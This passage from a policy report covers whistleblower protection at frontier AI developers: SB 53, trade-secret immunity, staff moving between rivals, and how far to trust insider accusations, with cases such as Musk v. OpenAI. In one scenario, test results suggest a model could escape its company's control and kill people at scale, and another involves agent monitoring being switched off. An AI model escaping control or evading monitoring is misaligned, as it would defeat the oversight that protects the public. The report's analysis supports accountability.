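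The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The pace of training is not one of them, so a company could leave out a promised slowdown. A company can also change its framework. It must publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but the Act does not require it to publish before acting on the change. It could drop a limit and start training weeks before telling the public.

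A broken commitment can also become reportable if it makes a developer's statements false. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers to misdescribe their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Staff can report a company to the SEC for lying to investors, which can break securities law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* adds that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff at listed companies whose reports involve fraud on shareholders. But securities law is poorly suited to broken voluntary commitments. An investor who believed a company was delaying a training run might be pleased to learn that it had secretly gone ahead. The lie would matter more to investors if its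 discovery could lose the company customers or lead to lawsuits.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims to consumers, could act if a company falsely advertised that a product had passed a safety test. It would have a weaker case over a model that no customer had used.

A breach may also create a danger that staff can report even if the breach is legal. In California only safety staff can do this, and only if the danger is catastrophic. Grassley's federal bill would cover all staff and set a lower threshold, but an employee would have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that employers could defend themselves by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, so it would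 not protect someone who reported only that a developer had broken its SB 53 framework.

### Government contracts and the EU code

Government contracts may give some staff broader protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public-sector whistleblower rules sometimes cover private employees when the government buys AI. One federal statute protects employees of contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a similar one covers employees of defence contractors. Neither requires the employee to work on safety or to expect 50 casualties. A developer would probably argue that the danger has to relate to the contract.

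According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. If one of them promised safety tests in its contract and billed for them without running them, it might have defrauded the government. Under the False Claims Act, as described by Legal 500, an employee could then sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered. S. 5601, a bill introduced in September, would require the largest suppliers to report their security measures with each bid and recertify them at least every 90 days. A false certification would be easier to prove than a broken promise in a press release, though the bill covers theft, sabotage and insider threats more than safety testing.

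Most of the large American developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, and breaking it is not automatically illegal. But the code spells out how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act to evaluate its most capable models and reduce serious risks, so a signatory that ignored it might well be breaking the Act. An employee who suspected this could report it to the AI Office. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model that a company never offers in Europe and uses only for its own research.

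### Confidentiality and trade secrets

California law overrides confidentiality agreements that would block a protected report, but trade-secret law applies even without a contract. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's design could easily qualify, and the size and timing of a training run might.

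Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, a person can get up to ten years in prison for taking or passing on a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone but its owner, knowing that this will harm the owner. In 2016 Congress added an exception for whistleblowers. Senator Patrick Leahy, quoted by the law firm Troutman, explained that it protects confidential disclosures to law enforcement or a lawyer, and disclosures in court papers filed under seal.

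The exception protects against both prosecution and civil lawsuits under federal and state trade-secret law. To qualify, a person must disclose the secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Suppose a tester sends California's Attorney General a log that shows her company skipped a test required by its framework, but also reveals how the model works. She is immune even if the company broke no law, as long as she genuinely suspected a violation. The exception would not protect her if she posted the log on X.

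The immunity applies to any "individual", which includes contractors and the staff of outside evaluators, whom SB 53 does not protect from retaliation. It doesn't excuse unauthorised access to the documents. A researcher who opened another team's restricted files to check a suspicion could therefore be in trouble for how she got the evidence, even if she gave it only to the Attorney General.

SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but the federal immunity covers only reports of suspected violations. A researcher who sent the state details of a dangerous but lawful model design would be protected from dismissal but might still face a trade-secret suit. She could argue that the suit was itself unlawful retaliation, though no court appears to have ruled on that.

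Courts have rarely applied the immunity. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity granted for first time under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a Pennsylvania ruling from March 2018, almost two years after the immunity became law. A dismissed manager had sued for discrimination, and her former employer countersued because she had given company secrets to her lawyer. The court found that the immunity covered the disclosure. Companies are supposed to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, but a company that leaves it out loses only the right to extra damages and lawyers' fees from the employee.

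An employee who cannot tell whether a broken promise is also illegal is probably safest asking a private lawyer first. The lawyer can compare the documents with the company's published framework before anyone contacts the state.

### A secret training run

Suppose several developers publicly agree not to train any model with more than 10^28 computing operations before July 2027. One of them, a large developer in California, secretly exceeds the limit. A safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities and an engineer who schedules computing jobs both find out.

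If the company put the limit in its framework, it has broken SB 53, and both can safely report it to the Attorney General. If the limit appears only in a joint announcement, exceeding it is probably legal, and whether there is a violation to report depends on what the company says. If its chief executive tells reporters that the company is keeping to the limit, that is probably a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, assuming the developers presented the limit as a precaution against catastrophe. If the company says nothing, there may be no violation to report.

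In that last case, the researcher can also report the danger if she has test results suggesting that the model could escape the company's control and kill people on a large scale. The number of operations alone would not be enough. The engineer could report such a danger only if another law covered him, such as the one for federal contractors.

A rival that is keeping to the limit has the most use for news of a breach, but it is also the riskiest recipient for the employee. The size and date of the run could help the rival plan its own training, so the company could claim that she disclosed a trade secret. She might avoid conviction by showing that she wanted to expose a breach and did not intend to help the rival commercially. That defence would protect her much less than immunity would, and she would have no protection against dismissal.

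### A skipped evaluation

The same company says in its framework that it will test every model for dangerous biological and cyber abilities before most of its staff use it. To save three weeks, managers release a new model to 2,000 engineers without the tests.

This breach is almost certainly reportable. SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and the company must follow what it wrote. The researcher and the engineer can both report the breach to the Attorney General without having to show that the model is dangerous. The Attorney General could also check what the company told the state, because large developers must send California regular summaries of their assessments of internal use.

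The engineer can read the published framework, but he does not have reasonable cause to think that nobody ran the tests just because he hasn't seen any results. A message from a manager saying that the tests would have to wait would probably be enough.

The answer is less certain if the framework is vague. A company that had given the model to only 40 engineers could say that its framework did not cover such limited use. If the framework did not address internal use, which is Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's, there would be no promise to break. Staff could still report that the framework was inadequate, since the Act requires it to cover internal use.

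An employee who told a journalist would have no protection in California. A trade-secret claim against her would be weak if she said only that the test had not taken place, because competitors could do little with that fact. But she would probably have broken her confidentiality agreement, and the company could dismiss her.

### A false answer to an evaluator

Suppose an embedded evaluator asks whether the company monitored its agents throughout a training run. A manager says yes, although an engineer had switched the monitoring off for nine days.

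On a plain reading, SB 53's ban on false statements covers a lie told privately to an evaluator, because the ban is not limited to public statements. The monitoring would have to be part of how the company manages catastrophic risk, or be required by its framework. No court has tested this reading. The company might also argue that the manager honestly believed the monitoring was on. The engineer can weaken that defence by sending the manager a written correction, since it is much harder to claim good faith if the manager then leaves the false answer uncorrected.

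Both employees can report the lie to the Attorney General or to a manager with authority over them. Neither has a clear legal right to tell the evaluator the company lied to. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may fear breaching confidentiality agreements when they talk to outside reviewers, and suggests that managers explain exactly what staff may share. Anthropic has told its employees that they can share most things with METR. An employee there could therefore argue that she had permission, but that permission would not give her statutory protection against retaliation.

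Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed, said that "talking to METR" was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Even if he is right, California's whistleblower laws do not appear to cover what he told METR. He would have a stronger claim if he had also reported a violation or a catastrophic danger to a manager and could show that the report contributed to his dismissal.

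Gitau and colleagues point out that Grassley's bill would not protect the evaluator's own staff from the developer they are evaluating, because the developer neither employs them nor pays them as contractors. They propose protecting anyone who has a written agreement giving them access to a company's unreleased systems.

The table gives the position in California for the three examples.

| Breach | Researcher to the Attorney General | Engineer to the Attorney General | Either to an evaluator | Either to a journalist | Either to a rival |
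|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training run | Protected if the limit is in the framework, the company lied about it, or there is a catastrophic danger | Protected if the limit is in the framework or the company lied about it | Depends on company permission | Unprotected; possible trade-secret claim | Unprotected; highest risk of a trade-secret claim |
| Skipped evaluation | Protected if the framework required it | Same, but he may lack evidence | Depends on company permission | Unprotected; weak trade-secret claim | Unprotected; weak trade-secret claim if no results are shared |
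| False answer to an evaluator | Probably protected | Probably protected | Depends on company permission | Unprotected; weak trade-secret claim | Unprotected; weak trade-secret claim if no technical details are shared |

### Should the law protect reports of broken promises?

A legislature could close the gap in the first example by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a developer has broken a public safety commitment and reports it to an official. Staff would find this rule easier to apply than the existing ones, because an engineer can compare a training run with a published limit but cannot easily estimate how many people a model might kill. The rule would also place little burden on honest companies. Bullock and Arnold argue that whistleblower protection only requires a company not to retaliate, and the same would be true here.

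One objection is that many promises are too vague for a court to apply, as the dispute over GPT-4o's tests showed. A law could avoid this problem by covering only commitments that include a number, a date or a named test, but it would then miss much of what developers have promised so far, including most of the Seoul commitments.

Companies would also worry about their secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that a law written too broadly might let disgruntled staff give technical secrets to competitors without penalty. But a report of a broken commitment can be very short. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests letting employees disclose only a very small amount of information to a verifier. For a training limit, the verifier might need little more than the date and size of the run. Congress would also have to extend the trade-secret immunity, because it doesn't cover reports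 of broken commitments that break no law.

The most serious objection to protecting these reports is that companies would promise less. SB 53 already gives them some incentive to do so, because a developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a demanding one. Protecting reports would strengthen that incentive by making breaches more likely to come out. The effect is probably modest, since SB 53's fines are small for these companies. A public retreat also does less harm to shared commitments than a secret breach. If a developer openly drops its training limit, its rivals can decide whether to keep theirs, but if it secretly ignores the limit, they may go on restricting their own training without knowing that it has stopped.

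Who receives the report is a harder problem, because the Attorney General may have no power to act on a broken commitment that violates no law, and the rivals relying on it might never learn of the breach. SB 53 lets the state pass employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't provide for telling other developers. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile. That would help, but the employee would have to reveal more and take a greater risk. It might be better for the state to investigate and then announce only whether the developer had kept its commitment.

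Congress could also make the promises binding. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to write plans for managing severe risks and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill would require published safety plans and protect whistleblowers (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Both would override some state AI laws, so staff in California could be worse off if the federal law required companies to publish a plan but not to follow it.

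## What do rivals learn when staff change employer?

Workers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, even if they return every file. A safety tester who moves from one frontier developer to another knows how her old employer tested its models last month, and her new employer would like to know whether that company is keeping its commitments. It can learn from her only what she saw and can lawfully repeat.

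### How many people move, and where they go

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire, an American venture capital firm that analyses career records. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) measured the share of employees still at their company two years after joining. They joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the figure for Anthropic, which started in 2021, covers only its earliest staff. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to make the opposite move, and almost 11 times more likely in the case of DeepMind.

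Zeki Data, a British company, made a newer count in August 2026, using public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Together, these three direct rivals took 60% of the people who left.

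The first two columns of figures in the table come from SignalFire, with the second taken from OODA Loop's report of SignalFire's data. The last column comes from Zeki.

| Developer | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost | Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
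| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |

The last two columns give very different figures for Anthropic. SignalFire counted engineers in general, while Zeki counted a narrower group that includes research scientists, which may explain some of the gap. Both ratios also rise when a company grows quickly, whether or not its staff are loyal. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year. The figures are better evidence of which way people are moving than of how many move.

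Neither set of ratios covers xAI. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives no figures for moves between AI developers, and explains that LinkedIn does not separate Meta's AI staff from its other employees, so the 64% probably describes the whole company. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, the people most likely to know about a breach. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who had co-led work on Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI. He would presumably know far more about how Google decides to release a model than most of the people Zeki counted. Only 19% of those who left DeepMind specialised in language models or systems that combine text with images and sound.

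Few useful witnesses may move. As a rough calculation, suppose 400 researchers and engineers leave DeepMind in a year (Zeki's published figures do not include the number). About 100 would go to Anthropic, and about 19 of those would be specialists in language models and similar systems. Perhaps two or three would have worked on safety testing.

Even fewer may move between OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that promised in September to admit evaluators. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, listed the main sources of recruits for each. Both lists consisted mostly of large technology companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, and neither company appeared on the other's list. Eight engineers may move from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moves the other way, but that ratio doesn't show how many people move in total.

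### What makes a move quick or slow

In California, a researcher can leave one developer and immediately join a rival, because state law voids non-compete clauses, which bar workers from joining a competitor. The legislature strengthened this rule in 2024. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that employees can now sue over such a clause, even one they signed in another state, and that employers had to tell staff that existing clauses were void.

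California's courts also reject the theory of inevitable disclosure, which some other states accept. Under that theory, a company can argue that a former employee would inevitably use its secrets in a similar job elsewhere. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that a California court refused to adopt the theory in 2002 because it would in effect create a non-compete clause.

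British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had held some of its British staff to clauses lasting up to a year, and paid them while they waited. A year's wait would make a recruit's knowledge much less useful to a rival, because most of the safety tests she remembered would concern models that DeepMind had already replaced.

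Equity affects both the decision to move and what people say afterwards. An offer of shares in a company about to list on the stock market can outweigh the loss of unvested equity, and current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that such offers from OpenAI and Anthropic were one reason for the departures. A researcher who leaves OpenAI may still own her vested shares, so she could lose a lot of money if she told her new colleagues about a scandal there and it became public.

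### What a recruit can convey without documents

Published safety reports rarely show roughly how large the testing team was, whether a bad result had ever delayed a launch, or how managers treated the person who raised it. Anyone who worked on the team would know all of this, even without having kept any files.

An employee who changes developers might also reveal her old employer's testing method by accident. If her new team plans to give a model ten attempts at each dangerous task and she remarks that ten is generous, her colleagues can guess that her old employer used fewer, even though she never described its method.

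Coxon's account of attitudes at OpenAI and Anthropic is the clearest public example of a recruit comparing two developers. In it, Coxon did not describe a breach at either company.

Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI in May 2024. He knew how much of the promised computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team had received, but it is not public whether he discussed this at Anthropic. OpenAI had made the pledge alone, so Anthropic had not relied on it.

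Recruits also pass information the other way when they do as Amodei asks and tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. This is good evidence that developers learn about one another's practices through hiring, but Anthropic wants this example known.

No public record shows a developer using a recruit's account to check whether a rival was keeping a shared commitment. It is reasonable to guess that the subject comes up, since people in every industry ask new colleagues about their last job. It is less certain that what recruits say ever reaches the people who decide whether to delay a model.

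### Combining several accounts

Each recruit will have seen only part of a compartmentalized company, so a rival would learn more by comparing the accounts of several. Suppose three testers leave the same developer in January, April and August. The first remembers a safety test taking three weeks, the second two weeks and the third one week. None of them has described a breach, but their accounts together show that the developer has been cutting its testing time. That would be useful to a rival that had promised equally thorough tests.

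The value of extra accounts depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the developer skips a required test, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a recruit is twice as likely to report hurried testing if the developer skips the test as if it does not. Each independent account then doubles the odds:

- One account raises the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.
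- Three independent accounts raise them to 8 to 4, a probability of 67%.
- Three recruits who all heard the same rumour count as one account, so the probability stays at 33%.

Staff who move to a rival from the same developer may often repeat the same secondhand story. Kokotajlo, for instance, learned of the Bing test in India from others at OpenAI. If several of his colleagues had moved to a rival and repeated the story, it would have sounded like several independent reports. That story was true, but a false one would have spread in the same way.

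### Evidence from Silicon Valley

Economists have studied how engineers carry knowledge between companies, mostly through patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, traced citations to important semiconductor patents. They found that knowledge tended to stay within certain regions, Silicon Valley above all, and that engineers moving between local companies helped to spread it.

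Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) found in *Learning-by-Hiring* that a new employer was more likely to build on a recruit's earlier work if the recruit's expertise was far from its own, and if the recruit worked outside the employer's main technical areas. This suggests that a developer with a weak testing team would learn more from an experienced tester than a developer that already tests in much the same way.

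*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. The rate was similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that the state's ban on non-competes plays some part. But in other industries Californians moved no more often than workers elsewhere, so the ban cannot be the whole explanation.

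These studies make it very likely that AI researchers carry techniques to their new employers, but they are much weaker evidence that researchers carry news of breaches. A company that hires an engineer can immediately use a better method, and economists can see the result in its patents. The company cannot use the news that a rival skipped a test in its products, so that news would not show up in patents.

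### The xAI lawsuits

A company that can't stop staff from joining a rival can still sue over the trade secrets they take. Mondaq reports that companies filed a record 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025. Among frontier developers, xAI brought the main test case.

xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of breaking his confidentiality agreement and stealing trade secrets. He had accepted a job at OpenAI, and xAI alleged that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account. A judge temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. According to Beck Reed Riden, Li's own court filings say that federal agents searched his home the day before xAI sued.

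xAI then sued OpenAI as well, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. OpenAI (2025) denied in its formal answer that it had improperly encouraged anyone to leave. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case but let xAI try again, because the complaint "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her.

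xAI's second attempt is the one that matters for knowledge in people's heads, because its claim had narrowed to a presentation that Li gave to OpenAI's engineers while they were recruiting him. In it, he allegedly disclosed how xAI had trained its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Even if Li had disclosed secrets, she reasoned, OpenAI had only received them passively, which is not enough to acquire a secret unlawfully.

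On 30 September, Lin refused OpenAI's request for about $1 million in legal fees. She found that xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not baseless enough to justify an award, according to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*. A developer that sues a rival on suspicion of taking its secrets can therefore lose without having to pay the rival's legal fees.

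Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that an OpenAI executive asked recruits about unreleased products by their internal codenames and told them to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. In August, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the claims false and speculative (Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Fights To Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*).

If a recruit happens to mention a hurried test at a rival, her new employer has probably done nothing wrong. A developer that wants to check on the rival would get much better evidence by interviewing every recruit from there about the rival's testing, its training schedule and the size of its training runs. But it would then be seeking the information rather than just receiving it, and a court might treat the schedule and the size of the runs as trade secrets.

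Losing a trade secrets case can be expensive. National Law Review's *$40 Million Trade Secrets Award Vacated Due To Trial Court Error* describes a case outside AI in which three engineers joined a competitor and allegedly took thousands of confidential files. A jury awarded their old employer $40 million, but an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2026 because the judge gave the jury incorrect instructions.

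A recruit who mentions only that her old employer skipped a test is less likely to face a trade-secret claim. That employer could still sue her for breach of confidentiality, even if it has no case against her new employer.

### How far to trust a recruit

A recruit's knowledge of her old employer ends on the day she leaves. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could begin and end during an employee's notice period, and anyone who left before it began could not report on it. A recruit can therefore describe her old employer's habits, which change slowly, much more reliably than its current conduct.

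A recruit also has reasons to shade the truth. Interviewers would like to hear that her old company is careless and theirs is responsible. People often resign because they are unhappy, so a rival will hear more complaints than it would from a random sample of staff. Recruits who took part in a breach know the most about it and have the least reason to mention it. Recruits who still own shares in their old employer have a reason to play down its failings, and the new employer may not know who they are.

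The same recruits also bring technical knowledge, since an engineer who can describe a secret training run can probably explain the technique that made it worthwhile. Both kinds of knowledge reach the rival together, so the old employer will probably limit what staff can see and publish. DeepMind has already introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and Nolan repeats a Financial Times report that DeepMind's new rules made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in its products. Under such limits, rivals will get a larger share of their information from recruits, but those recruits will have seen less.

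### Suspicion or grounds for action?

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what it plans to do. Three independent accounts and a 67% probability of a breach are enough to justify asking a question, but they leave a one-in-three chance that the rival has complied. If the developer dropped its own precautions on that basis, it might break a working agreement because of gossip. The rival could then learn from its own recruits that the developer had stopped complying, and stop too.

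Recruits' accounts can therefore help a developer decide where to look, but they are too weak on their own to justify retaliation. The developer could raise its concern privately with the rival, although it would need legal advice before discussing both companies' plans. It could also suggest that the recruit ask her own lawyer about reporting a suspected violation of law to California's Attorney General. The federal trade-secret immunity would cover such a report. Her new employer would not have to hear the details, which would also protect it from a lawsuit.

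An embedded evaluator could make the best use of a tip because it can open the test logs. For example, a developer could tell METR that a rival's August test deserves a closer look, without repeating any technical detail. METR could follow up such a tip about Anthropic, because their agreement covers company practices. A similar tip about OpenAI might not be followed up, because none of the four assessments OpenAI agreed to in November covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

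## What happens when rivals make use of insider accusations?

A developer that hears a rival has skipped a test can publicise the accusation, use it in a lawsuit or take it to a regulator, and it may gain from doing so even if the accusation is wrong. The best-documented example is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which put former insiders under oath and ended without a ruling on his main claim.

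### Why a rival would encourage accusations

One reason rivals use insider accusations is recruitment, since researchers who lose trust in their employer may move to a competitor. Musk has long been interested in OpenAI's staff. *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026) describes an email in which he told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had no problem with pitching jobs to people at OpenAI.

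An accusation can also bring an investigation that slows the accused company down. A lawsuit does the same and lets the accuser demand internal documents. Accusations can affect public opinion too, which matters more when a company is about to sell shares, as OpenAI was during the trial. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself in court as a leading advocate for AI safety and OpenAI as consumed by profit.

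These motives can damage a shared commitment. Suppose three developers have promised to run the same safety tests before each release, and one of them spreads a false story that another has stopped. The third may believe it and stop its own testing. A developer that wants to abandon the promise is the most likely to spread such a story, because it can use the story as an excuse.

### Musk v. OpenAI

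Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and was its main early funder. He launched xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed its charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of both men, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

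The twelve former employees who backed Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025 were worried about the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. They argued that this would contradict OpenAI's charter and betray the staff and donors who had relied on it, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). The 2018 charter also matters to other developers because OpenAI promised in it to stop competing with a careful rival, and to help it, if that rival came close to building human-level AI first.

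At the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, the most specific safety evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that when asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. techyes, a site that reposts The Verge's coverage, adds that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went to the safety board.

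By Murati's account, the model did get its review, because she didn't take Altman's word for it. Musk's lawyer, however, asked one of his expert witnesses to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If the lawyer and Murati were talking about the same model, her testimony supports the charge that Altman misled her but undercuts the charge that OpenAI skipped the review, a difference a rival has little reason to point out.

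Other witnesses were less specific. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described the company's shift from research to products and cited Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in India. Kokotajlo had described the India episode two years earlier and Microsoft had confirmed it, so Campbell's sworn testimony added little. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

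The documents were mostly about character and money. In a deposition, lawyers read from a 52-page memo in which Ilya Sutskever told the board that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Musk's side also used Brockman's private journal. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes a 2017 entry in which Brockman asked himself what would "take me to $1B". Neither document shows what happened to a particular safety test.

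On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding immediately. The jurors did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk's own attempts to hire its staff should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the finding confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Because the jury decided only that the deadline had passed, its finding does not show whether Murati was right.

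### Proven and alleged support

Musk's side paid outside experts to testify. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the court that he charged $1,500 an hour and had earned between $300,000 and $375,000. The computer scientist Stuart Russell charged $5,000 an hour, according to AP's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom over Elon Musk's Trial*. Russell had endorsed the right-to-warn letter in 2024, so Musk's payment was not the source of his concern. No payment to the former employees who testified or signed the brief appears to have come to light.

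The closest case to a developer's owner secretly paying for claims about a rival comes from an April 2026 report in The New Yorker. Gizmodo quotes its finding that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, circulated dozens of pages of research attacking Altman. No court has tested this finding. The material Gizmodo describes also concerned Altman's companies and associates, and it does not include insiders' evidence about safety.

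On 6 April, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs also accused Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of working together against the company. ArcaMax reports that California was reviewing the letter and that spokespeople for Musk and Meta did not immediately respond. These are still only allegations, and OpenAI made them a few weeks before a trial against Musk.

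### How much to believe

Bayes' rule, which lets a developer combine recruits' accounts, also shows how far a rival's backing should weaken an accusation:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the accusation if there was a breach ÷ chance of it if there was not)

Suppose again that a listener starts from odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) that a developer skipped a required test. All the numbers in the table are invented.

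| Who makes the accusation | Chance if the developer skipped the test | Chance if it did not | Ratio | Probability of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee who gives up a large sum to speak | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 83% |
| Former employee with nothing much to gain or lose | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |
| Former employee with a rival's backing | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |

A rival's backing makes a true accusation more likely, because a witness who has a lawyer and a job offer is less afraid to speak. But it makes a false accusation more likely by a larger factor, because an accuser can now be rewarded for a story that isn't true. The ratio of the two likelihoods falls from 10 to 3. The accusation still more than doubles the listener's original estimate of the probability of a violation, so ignoring it would be a mistake.

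The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. If a rival's backing raised the chance of a false accusation only to 6%, the ratio would stay at 10 and the backing would not matter. The listener needs to know how much the rival offered and whether it offered the same for an honest answer that cleared the accused company. Paying a witness's legal fees whatever she says is much less worrying than paying a bonus for a damaging story.

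A rival's offer of help also makes silence somewhat more reassuring, because staff who could easily have found a generous sponsor still made no accusation. If nobody accuses the developer, the listener's estimate falls from 20% to about 15% when no rival is offering help, and to about 11% when one is.

### When a company blames a competitor

The opposite mistake is to treat every critic as a rival's agent. In 2025 OpenAI used the Musk lawsuit to demand documents from critics of its restructuring. Particle News reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. Six had no part in the case, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. The subpoenas sought information about donors and any communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg.

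Nathan Calvin of Encode was one of the recipients. According to the account reprinted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinner time with a demand that covered, among other things, his private communications about SB 53, which Encode had co-sponsored. Calvin believes OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and says Musk has no involvement with Encode.

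OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk had funded Encode. Kwon said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder. A judge would probably want to know if a plaintiff had secretly paid for a supporting brief. It is less clear why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a whistleblower bill to find out. The groups that Particle News names deny taking Musk's money. Calvin has since criticised Anthropic's safety policy too, which makes him an unlikely front for Anthropic.

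Some of the groups said the subpoenas had led insurers to refuse them cover. An employee who saw this might decide that contacting a campaign group was too risky, for her and for the group.

Even proof that a rival funded an accusation would not show that it was false. If 20 of 100 cases like the one in the table's last row involved a real breach, the rival's backing would produce 12 true accusations and 16 false ones. A company board that dismissed all 28 as a competitor's campaign would be right about 16 of them but would miss 12 breaches.

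### What makes a report credible whoever benefits

When people suspect a witness's motives, documents are the best answer, since a rival's money does not change the dates in a test log. A rival can still choose which documents people see. Brockman's journal entry, for example, is real, but a reader cannot judge it fairly without the rest of the journal.

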